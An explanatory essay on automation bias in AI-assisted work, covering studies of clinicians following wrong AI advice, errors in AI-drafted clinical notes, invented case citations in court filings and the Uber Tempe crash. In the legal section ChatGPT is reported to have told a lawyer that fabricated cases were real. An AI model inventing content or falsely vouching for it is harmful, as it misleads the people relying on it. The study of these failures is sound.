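By the end of the heart-sound experiment, the AI was always wrong, but participants still accepted 42% of its answers. People can make such commission errors without trusting the machine blindly. For example, a radiologist might open a head scan on which an AI tool has marked a bleed that isn't there. She sees the mark before forming a view, so she starts out thinking there is probably a bleed. She looks hardest at the marked spot and searches for signs that fit a bleed. A faint bright patch that she would otherwise have dismissed now looks enough like one. She has no obvious reason to keep looking, so she signs the report.

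People tend to give too much weight to the first piece of information they receive (anchoring) and to look for evidence that supports what they already expect (confirmation bias). Together, these biases can produce automation bias even in someone who believes she has checked the output.

Eye tracking provides some evidence that AI advice narrows people's search. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment in which ten NHS breast-screening readers read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers found a median of 71% of cancers without the prompts and 39% with them. With the prompts, they also looked at these cases less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. These were omission errors, in which the AI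 wrongly gave the all-clear, so the experiment is weaker evidence about what happens when an AI flags something harmless as suspicious.

People can accept AI advice for different reasons. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had changed their rating of a mammogram after seeing an AI's output. Some said the AI had flagged something they had overlooked, and about as many said they trusted it more than their own first judgment. When residents kept their rating but changed their confidence in it, they most often cited trust in the AI as the reason. A wrong output can therefore make someone more confident in a mistake they had already made.

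Some people who agree with a wrong AI would have made the same mistake without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant generated diagnoses in every consultation but displayed them in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% if they couldn't. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred anyway, and the remaining 17-point difference was not statistically significant.

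### Anchoring and automation bias in pathology

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) measured anchoring and automation bias separately in the same people. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with a working AI model's predictions on screen. The model was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others.

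Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring by how far experts' second estimates moved towards the AI's prediction. For automation bias, they counted only cases where the expert's first estimate was right, the AI was wrong, and the expert's second estimate was wrong. An estimate was right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that a common DNA test requires.

The same degree of anchoring on the AI may or may not count as automation bias under these definitions. Suppose 35% of the cells in an image are tumour cells and the AI predicts 12%. A pathologist who first estimated 40% and moves halfway towards the AI's prediction ends up at 26%, which is less accurate but still on the correct side of the threshold. A colleague who first estimated 32% and also moves halfway ends up at 22%, on the wrong side. Both anchored on the AI to the same degree, but only the colleague's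 error counts as automation bias.

In the experiment, the AI's prediction had almost as much weight in the final estimate as the expert's own first estimate (0.44 against 0.55). But automation bias, where the AI led an expert from the right side of the 25% threshold to the wrong one, occurred in only 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%). In another 29, the AI led an expert from the wrong side to the right one. Although more of these switches were harmful than helpful, experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average with the AI than without it. Whether the AI helped therefore depends partly on whether a clinic needs a good estimate or a correct decision at the threshold.

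The 7% figure is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right and could not have caused this error. Among experts who had the right answer and then received wrong advice, the share who switched to a wrong one must be higher. But some experts would probably have crossed the threshold on a second look even without advice, and no comparison group repeated the task without AI.

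The anchoring figure has a similar weakness. The expert and the AI judged the same image, so the expert's second estimate could move closer to the AI's by becoming more accurate, without the AI influencing it. However, Rosbach and colleagues still found a weaker pull towards the AI's predictions when those predictions were poor. Moving halfway towards a good independent adviser is sensible, and people typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice, but it is worrying that the experts could not fully disregard bad advice.

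### Time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues gave the experts ten seconds per image for half of the task. Automation bias occurred in 19 of 280 cases both with and without the countdown. But when it did occur, the final estimate was off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. The experts also gave the AI's predictions more weight under time pressure (0.48 against 0.41).

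The evidence is stronger for the increase in weight than for the increase in severity, which is based on 19 widely varying cases in each condition. Rosbach and colleagues also cite conflicting earlier studies, one in which people relied on automation more under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. A countdown is also a poor imitation of a busy clinic, where the pressure comes from the number of cases waiting and a pathologist can still spend longer on a difficult one.

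### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how wrong suggestions affect radiologists. They had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system a good record. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

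| Radiologists | Number | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of experience according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were more likely than either other group to follow a suggestion that was too high, which could lead to needless tests.

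The 60-point drop among inexperienced readers is the difference between their accuracy with right AI suggestions and with wrong ones, so it doesn't isolate the harm done by wrong advice. The researchers acknowledged that they had not compared these readings with readings made without AI, Diagnostic Imaging reported. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, for instance, right suggestions would have raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones would have lowered it by 40.

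The system was also simulated, and it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use. Its high error rate exaggerates the effect on overall accuracy. With 30% of suggestions wrong, the figures imply that the very experienced group rated about 71% of the 40 mammograms correctly. If they behaved the same way with a system that was wrong 5% of the time, they would get about 80% right. But radiologists might follow an even larger share of wrong suggestions if these were rare. In the visual search experiment by Matzen and colleagues, people were less likely to notice an AI's errors when it was highly accurate.

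Sánchez concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect is in routine screening. Wrong ratings did not affect any patients, which may have made participants less careful. AI support can also help overall even if radiologists are susceptible to its errors. In MASAI, a large randomised screening trial in Sweden, it increased the number of cancers found.

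### What experience changes

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment that, unlike Dratsch and colleagues' study, compared readers' judgments with and without AI. Nine readers examined 20 scans of brain arteries both ways. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 63.3% of readings without AI but only 23.3% with it. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60% to 46.7%. For very experienced readers, it was 63.3% both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the lack of change in the most experienced group may be partly luck.

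Experience probably helps because it gives people something to compare the advice with. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that medical students deferred to wrong AI advice more than experienced primary care physicians did. Xu, one of the researchers, explained that experts can judge an AI's explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

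But experience may also make people follow all advice less, including good advice. Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced experts moved less towards the AI's predictions, as did experts who had been more confident in their unaided estimates. Their measure did not distinguish right predictions from wrong ones, so we can't tell whether the experienced experts were better at judging when to listen or simply listened less. However, experts who felt surer of an AI-assisted estimate had usually moved further towards the AI, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor sign that they have checked the AI's output independently.

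### AI training as a safeguard

If inexperience makes people vulnerable, teaching them about AI might protect them. Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a randomised trial with physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They described it in a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, and published it in the journal NEJM AI in 2026.

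The 44 physicians had 75 minutes to work through six written cases. They could use conventional diagnostic resources and, optionally, recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the physicians had access to its unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

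In the preprint, physicians offered unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those offered flawed ones scored 73.3%. Their leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively. These averages cover all six cases, but the flawed group's recommendations contained errors in only three. If the groups did equally well on the other three, their average scores on the cases with errors differed by about 23 points. Consulting the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

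The physicians in this trial were still swayed by wrong advice after 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. The trained physicians lost 23 points on the flawed cases, and untrained physicians might have lost 30 or the same 23. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to randomise the training as well as the errors. This trial therefore provides no evidence to support a hospital's use of an AI literacy course as its main safeguard. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial that added prompts for 72 AI-trained physicians.

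### When outcomes contradict the AI

Physicians in these experiments did not learn whether they had been right. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors would stop following a faulty AI once they could see what happened to their patients. It reports two online experiments with 223 people who said they were practising doctors.

Each participant saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The participant decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The classification had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it.

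| | Supposedly high sensitivity | Supposedly low sensitivity | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89.3% | 55.7% | |
| Experiment 1: judged effectiveness (0–100) | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| Experiment 2: share treated | 78.3% | 36.8% | |
| Experiment 2: judged effectiveness (0–100) | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

In the first experiment, the average doctor left about 13 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated. Six or seven more of these patients would have recovered with the drug. In the second experiment, doctors believed that the classification was meaningful and that a useless drug worked.

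Participants' own treatment decisions partly explain why they did not learn from the outcomes. In the second experiment, the average doctor treated about 23 "high sensitivity" patients and saw 16 recover, but treated only 11 "low sensitivity" patients and saw eight recover. Someone who remembers only the number of successes will think the drug works twice as well in the first group. They must compare recovery *rates* to discover that the classification is wrong. They must also compare treated patients with untreated ones to discover that the drug is useless, but the average doctor left only six or seven "high sensitivity" patients untreated. Because the AI's label influenced whom doctors treated, the evidence they collected seemed to support the label.

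This account fits the finding that doctors who treated more "low sensitivity" patients also judged the drug more effective for them. The correlation can't establish which came first, because doctors who thought the drug was working may have prescribed it more. In the first experiment, neither participants' general attitudes to AI nor their views of this AI's reliability predicted how strongly the labels affected their treatment decisions.

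Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been partly reasonable. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, had no medical histories to consult, and may have assumed that someone had validated the classification. In ordinary practice, doctors are expected to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. These reasons justify the early decisions better than the final judgments, which participants made after seeing all 60 outcomes.

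It is also unclear how much of the effect is specific to AI. People may follow wrong AI advice largely for the same reasons they follow other wrong advice. In an earlier study of the general public, Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern without presenting the classification as the work of an AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which wrong advice impaired physicians' diagnoses about equally whether the physicians thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

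### Rejecting good advice

People also ignore advice that would have helped them. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a language model, had a median score of 76%, not significantly different from the 74% scored by those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that physicians may have prompted the model badly or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first diagnosis, but they did not test these explanations.

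If physicians did stick to their first diagnosis, anchoring could explain both why they follow wrong AI advice and why they reject correct advice. They may anchor on the AI's answer if they see it first, or on their own diagnosis if they have already made one. Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* that conflict is unavoidable, because an algorithm can outperform physicians only by sometimes disagreeing with them. They think physicians don't know how to handle these disagreements, even when the algorithm could lead them to the right answer.

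Whether people follow wrong advice may also depend on the type of task. Researchers call the tendency to disregard an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes "algorithm aversion". De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, observe that most studies of it involve predictions about the future, such as sales or whether a defendant will return to court. Automation bias research has mostly involved diagnosis, where a right answer already exists. Even the best forecaster is often wrong, so users of a forecasting tool see many errors that could lead them to disregard it.

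### What the child-welfare screeners had

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who were doing their real jobs and did better than most of the participants described so far. The workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each case's risk from 1 to 20. It labelled the highest-risk cases "mandatory", which meant that a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that a technical fault had made some scores too high or too low, so the researchers could examine how workers had responded to wrong scores without deliberately exposing any child to one.

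The workers' decisions followed risk more closely after the tool was introduced, so they had not ignored it. But they often departed from it when it was wrong. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they called for an investigation in almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case or provided services for more than half of the underestimated cases they looked into, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the workers had recognised real risk.

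The screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases displayed as mandatory, and 57% of those displayed that way only because the tool had malfunctioned. The nine-point difference shows that they could recognise some false alarms, but they still investigated most of them. Some of these cases may have warranted investigation for reasons outside the score. Screeners may also have hesitated to override the label because they needed a supervisor's approval, and because wrongly closing a case could leave a child in danger. The screeners' decisions are therefore stronger evidence that people can avoid omission errors than that they can avoid commission errors.

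De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success, though they could not test them separately. The workers heard the call, which the tool did not use. They could also look up the county's records, and had time to do so. Part of the fault was that the tool read some entries as zero, so a family's history might be missing from the score but still visible to the worker. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed.

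The mammogram readers had much less information for checking the suggestions. They saw the same image that the supposed AI's suggestions were based on, and the experiment gave them no other source that could reveal a mistake. The doctors in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues had independent evidence from patient outcomes, but they had to work out the recovery rates themselves, and the AI's labels had already influenced which patients they treated.

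People who have independent information can still follow wrong advice. Wrong recommendations lowered the scores of the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan, even though they had the case descriptions and conventional resources. One likely difference is that the screeners' job already required them to listen to the caller, whatever score the tool gave, whereas a physician who reads a plausible diagnosis must decide to do extra work to test it.

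The screeners' earlier experience of assessing calls without a score may have mattered just as much. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired after the tool's introduction, who have never done this, would be as good at recognising a wrong score.

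## Checking text that an AI has written

The child-welfare screeners had a single score to accept or question. A doctor who reviews an AI-written discharge letter may have thirty statements to compare with the patient's record, and any of them could be wrong. She also has to notice anything the letter leaves out, such as an allergy, and checking each statement in the letter won't reveal that.

The quality of the writing is little help in finding errors in AI text. A tired colleague's muddled paragraph hints that the content may be wrong, but a language model can write a false sentence as smoothly as a true one. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, which covered 100 hospital stays, reviewers liked the AI's narratives as much as the physicians', although the AI's were more likely to contain errors. The AI's narratives were more concise and coherent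 but less comprehensive, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*.

### Verification cost

Using AI for a task saves time only if checking and correcting its output takes less time than doing the task without it. Suppose a doctor needs ten minutes to read a patient's record and write a discharge letter. An AI drafts the letter in seconds, and the draft contains 30 statements. Finding the basis for each one in the record takes an average of 12 seconds, or six minutes for all 30. Reading the record for anything missing from the draft takes another three minutes, and corrections take one. The review therefore takes ten minutes, so the AI has saved the doctor no time.

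time saved = time to write − (number of statements × time to check each + time to look for omissions + time to correct)

If the doctor checks only the ten statements that seem most important and doesn't look for omissions, she finishes in three minutes and saves seven. All seven minutes come from the checks she skipped, so a hospital can't have both that saving and a full check.

The effort needed to check AI-written text depends on the reviewer and the tool. A doctor who has just seen the patient can check much of an AI-written letter from memory, while a colleague covering the shift must look everything up. Some tools link each sentence to its source, so reviewers can find the information faster.

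In a small trial at Kyoto University Hospital, AI drafts seemed to speed up discharge summaries but slow down referrals. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, had 17 eye doctors prepare both documents for six simulated patients, either from scratch or by editing AI drafts. Those who edited drafts took about 59 seconds less per summary and 53 seconds more per referral, though neither difference was statistically significant. A referral took about three minutes to write from scratch, compared with about seven for a summary, so there was less time to save. The doctors also prepared each referral right after the same patient's summary, when they already knew the case.

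Editing seemed to improve the documents. On a ten-point scale, graders gave the edited summaries 7.8, the summaries written from scratch 6.9 and the unedited drafts 6.0. The corresponding scores for referrals were 8.0, 6.8 and 5.3. A hospital might therefore want the drafts even if they save no time.

Replies to patients' messages are often short too. Errors and unnecessary details in AI-drafted replies can leave doctors with more editing, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). The researcher Timothy Burdick told Today's Hospitalist that a doctor who has to edit 75% of a message may spend more time and energy than if they had written it from scratch. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined a large New York health system where the software drafted a reply to every message,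 including the 80% that nobody answered. Any time staff spent looking at drafts for those unanswered messages was wasted.

People may still find the work easier when it takes just as long. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026) describes a five-week pilot in which clinicians used AI drafts for 20% of their replies. The clinicians reported less workload and exhaustion, but spent no less time reading and writing. The paper also describes the use of AI for rehabilitation discharge summaries, where the median completion time fell from 23 minutes to 10. But 9 of the 11 summaries sampled for a safety check contained at least one error that a therapist needed to deal with, so the time saving is worthwhile only if 10 minutes is long enough to find such errors.

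### Four kinds of error

AI-written text can go wrong in at least four ways, and each needs a different check. The examples below come from an invented letter about a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and has just started an antibiotic for a chest infection.

| Error | Example | What the reviewer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Addition without support | The letter reports advice to stop smoking, which nobody gave | Look for a basis in the source and find none |
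| Omission | The letter leaves out his penicillin allergy | Start from the source and look for each important fact in the letter |
| Wrong detail | The letter gives his warfarin dose as 3 mg instead of 5 mg | Compare the detail with the source |
| True statements, wrong conclusion | The letter correctly reports a normal clotting test and the new antibiotic, then concludes that he needs no more tests | Notice that the test came before the antibiotic, which can strengthen warfarin's effect |

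The last kind takes the most work to check. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) divides verifying an AI's medical answer into three steps. The doctor checks that the cited sources exist and contain the claimed information, then that the AI has interpreted them correctly, and finally that its conclusion follows from the combined evidence and suits the patient. The first step is straightforward, but the last may require the doctor to repeat most of the reasoning the AI was supposed to save them. Ashoo notes that there is little direct evidence on how well doctors catch a wrong conclusion when every citation is accurate.

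Researchers often call made-up content a "hallucination", but they define the term differently, so the rates they report are hard to compare. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) counted any sentence in a note that the consultation transcript did not support. Other researchers count only things that nobody discussed, and put remarks attributed to the wrong person in a separate category.

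### How often drafts contain errors

Asgari and colleagues, who were developing their own note-writing software, show how much work a full check involves. They generated 450 notes from transcripts of primary care consultations, using 18 set-ups. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript with the note. A senior clinician settled their disagreements. An average note had about 29 sentences and its transcript about 110.

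The doctors found 191 unsupported sentences out of 12,999 (1.47%), and judged that 84 of them could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. They also found 1,712 omissions and judged 286 of them to be that serious. Serious omissions were more than three times as common as serious unsupported sentences. A reader would have had little chance of finding the omissions without checking the notes against the transcripts.

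Unsupported sentences were also rare, at about one in 68, and reviewers tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. But the rates varied greatly with the instructions the researchers gave the model. One set-up produced one serious addition in 25 notes, and another produced 25 serious additions.

Doctors using a commercial AI scribe in real clinics reported similar problems. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, describe a two-month pilot in 2024 at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used the scribe for 7,545 notes. They assessed 356 of the drafts and rated each error by the harm it could do if left uncorrected.

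| Problem in the draft | Notes affected (of 356) |
|---|---|
| Something the physician would have included was missing | 64 (18%) |
| Made-up information | 41 (11.5%) |
| Information from the visit that was wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) |
| Possible bias against a group of patients | 4 (1.1%) |
| Any error with a potential for serious harm | 19 (5.3%) |

One draft added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another left out a patient's account of weight loss and fatigue. If the 5.3% rate held for the whole pilot, about 400 drafts contained an error this serious.

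These rates are for drafts, so they don't show how many errors reached the patients' records. They may be too low, because the physicians were assessing notes of their own visits and could report only the errors they noticed. The physicians had also volunteered to try the scribe and assessed fewer notes than the researchers had asked for, which could have biased the rates in either direction.

Doctors' own notes contain errors as well. Asgari and colleagues cite estimates that the average human-written clinical note has at least one error and four omissions. In a study reported by Imperial College London, 12 doctors judged summaries of 1,294 hospital stays without knowing which ones an AI had written. They approved 92% of the AI's summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of those written by clinicians. This is good evidence that doctors found the AI's summaries acceptable, but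 weaker evidence that the summaries were accurate, because doctors can approve a summary without noticing an error in it.

### Which errors reviewers catch

Clinicians reviewing AI-drafted discharge documents in a paediatric emergency department caught most errors of one kind but missed most of another. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the trial, which was posted as a preprint on medRxiv. The researchers randomised 153 children who were going home. Clinicians either assembled a child's documents from templates, as usual, or reviewed drafts by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

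Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions (82%) but corrected only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations (27%). An expansion is wrong if, for example, a doctor writes "RTA" to mean a road traffic accident and the AI expands it to "renal tubular acidosis", a kidney disorder.

Clinicians who know the patient may catch an unsupported addition more easily than a wrongly expanded abbreviation, because the addition is new to them. A wrong expansion appears where they expect a term, and it often sounds medically plausible. They may also know what the abbreviation meant and read the correct meaning into the sentence. The trial did not test these explanations, and clinicians may have noticed some wrong expansions but thought them too minor to correct.

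The researchers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records as seriously consequential. That is reassuring, but only 58 of those records were AI-drafted, so the true rate for AI-drafted records could still be as high as about 5%. The trial's main outcome was how well families understood the discharge information, and the two groups did equally well.

Clinicians in this department changed 83% of the drafts but left 16 of the 22 wrong expansions in place, so counting edits alone would have made their review look more careful than it was. A low edit rate is just as hard to interpret. Wang and Wang point out that it may mean good drafts, superficial review or automation bias. In the Davis pilot, physicians left 143 of 960 notes unedited, and the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% between physicians. Leaving one note in seven alone may have been reasonable, since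 about two-thirds of the notes that the physicians assessed had no reported problem. To find out what reviewers miss, a hospital has to compare the original drafts with both the source and the final records.

Edits can also make a good draft worse. At a South Korean hospital, AI-drafted notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for completeness before emergency physicians edited them and 4.23 afterwards, according to JUCM. The physicians had apparently cut some useful information, though the edited notes still scored higher than those they wrote manually (4.03).

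Reviewers have done much worse in simulations. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. Epocrates reports that between 13 and 15 of the physicians failed to deal with these errors adequately. According to Medical Economics, all but one sent at least one reply that still contained an error.

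Junior clinicians caught even fewer errors in a study published in npj Digital Medicine in September 2026. Ashoo reports that they worked through simulated encounters that included medical information written by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and detected only 15.8% of its hallucinations. About 13% of the clinicians detected none.

The participants also did no better when the clinical stakes were higher, although higher stakes should have made them more willing to question a statement. Perhaps they did not become more suspicious, or perhaps the false statements gave so little cause for suspicion that extra caution made no difference. To tell which, we would also need to know how often they questioned true statements.

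The gap between 15.8% in this study and 82% for unsupported additions in the emergency department is probably due to differences in what the reviewers knew. The emergency clinicians were reviewing documents about real patients whose records they could consult, while the junior clinicians had to recognise false medical information in a simulation. But the studies also differed in the AI model, the reviewers' experience and the kinds of error, so they can't show how much each difference mattered.

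### Invented cases in court filings

A lawyer can check whether a cited court decision exists by searching for it in a legal database, usually in under a minute. But lawyers have filed many documents that cite decisions an AI made up.

The best-known example is Mata v. Avianca, a passenger's injury claim against an airline in New York. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer for the passenger, used ChatGPT for legal research, and the resulting brief cited six decisions that did not exist. Schwartz later told the court that he had not realised ChatGPT could invent cases. He had tried to check by asking ChatGPT whether a case was real, and accepted its answer that it was. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading the decisions. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

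The publicity did not stop the problem. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material in filings, and it passed 500 entries in autumn 2025. Many involve people representing themselves, who may not know how to look up a case. The database can't provide an error rate because it can include only the inventions that somebody noticed, and nobody knows how many filings used AI without such errors.

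Courts have also imposed heavier penalties. In Lacey v. State Farm, a California insurance dispute, a lawyer used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who put its contents into a brief without knowing that AI had been used. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two were to decisions that did not exist. Nobody at either firm had checked them. In May 2025 a court-appointed official ordered the firms to pay about $31,000 and wrote that the false citations had almost persuaded him. Two months later, in Johnson v. Dunn, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case and publicly reprimanded them, reasoning that fines and embarrassment were evidently not enough to deter lawyers.

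A quick check prevents errors only if somebody does it. Schwartz didn't look for invented cases because he didn't know they were possible, and when he became concerned he consulted the same system that had produced them. In Lacey, lawyers at each firm could assume that someone else had checked. The emergency clinicians may have had a similar problem with abbreviations. Looking one up in the patient's notes takes seconds, but a clinician will do it only if the expansion seems doubtful.

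If a firm looks up every citation before filing, whoever wrote it, nobody has to become suspicious first. This would have caught the six fake decisions in Mata, but it would not catch a false quotation from a real case. In Noland v. Land of the Free, a California lawyer wrote his own appeal brief, used ChatGPT to improve the writing, and filed it without reading the result. The appeal court found that 21 of the 23 quotations from cases in his opening brief were fabricated, though most of the cases existed. It fined him $10,000 in September 2025. To find those errors, he would have had to open each decision and search for the quoted words. Checking whether a genuine decision supports the argument takes longer, because the lawyer has to read it.

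## Supervising systems that act on their own

A doctor reviewing an AI-drafted letter can take another minute to check a dose, but someone supervising a self-driving car may have only seconds to respond after hours with nothing to do.

### The stages of a takeover

To take over from an automated system, a person has to notice a problem, understand it, decide to intervene and act. Suppose a driver supervising a car at 45 mph needs one second to notice a hazard, one to understand it, half a second to decide and half a second to reach the brake. The car covers 66 feet every second, so it travels almost 200 feet before it starts to slow down.

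People notice a problem later if they are looking elsewhere or if the system fails without raising an alarm. They also take longer to understand it if they haven't been following events.

A driver supervising an automated car can be slow to decide whether to brake because the car may be about to deal with the hazard itself. Unnecessary hard braking can also cause a crash, so waiting is sometimes sensible, but it leaves less time to act. Once the driver decides to brake, doing so takes longer if they are holding a phone than if their foot is already above the brake.

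### Vigilance and complacency

People get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch for them. This decline, called the vigilance decrement, is separate from the prevalence effect. Researchers have found it in people who watch computer networks for intruders, supervise semi-automated trains or monitor industrial plants.

Automation complacency instead comes from the system's good record. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. In the study, 40 people flew a simple PC flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed either high or low throughout for some participants and switched between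 high and low every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, participants whose automated routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than those whose routine varied in reliability. Varying reliability probably gives people more reason to keep checking.

When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was, so boredom alone can't explain the misses. Participants with other work seem to have shifted their attention from the routine to that work.

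*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people flying a simulated aircraft with and without a computer to monitor it. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. The participants were 80 students, who each flew eight flights of just over eight minutes. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target, press a button at certain points on a map, and respond within ten seconds when a gauge entered its red zone.

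Half of the participants had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Participants knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always right.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six where the aid was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | Not applicable |
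| Correct responses, of the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

People with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for people working without it. Too much trust doesn't seem to be the reason, since participants thought on average that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They could doubt the aid and still stop checking the gauges, because steering required constant attention and the aid usually announced events in time.

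The aid still improved performance overall. Correct responses rose by about 11 on the events it handled properly and fell by about six on the others. Whether the gain is worth the loss depends on what the aid misses. A few extra missed map points would matter little in a real aircraft, but a missed engine failure could destroy it.

According to the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency occurs in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't overcome it. Students in a simulator may still behave differently from pilots.

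### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving software, and one operator sat at the wheel to supervise it. The timeline below comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash.

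| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving at 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman, classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" several times | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Changes to "bicycle", still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Changes to "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
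| 1.2 | Changes to "bicycle", directly in the car's path, and holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer left |

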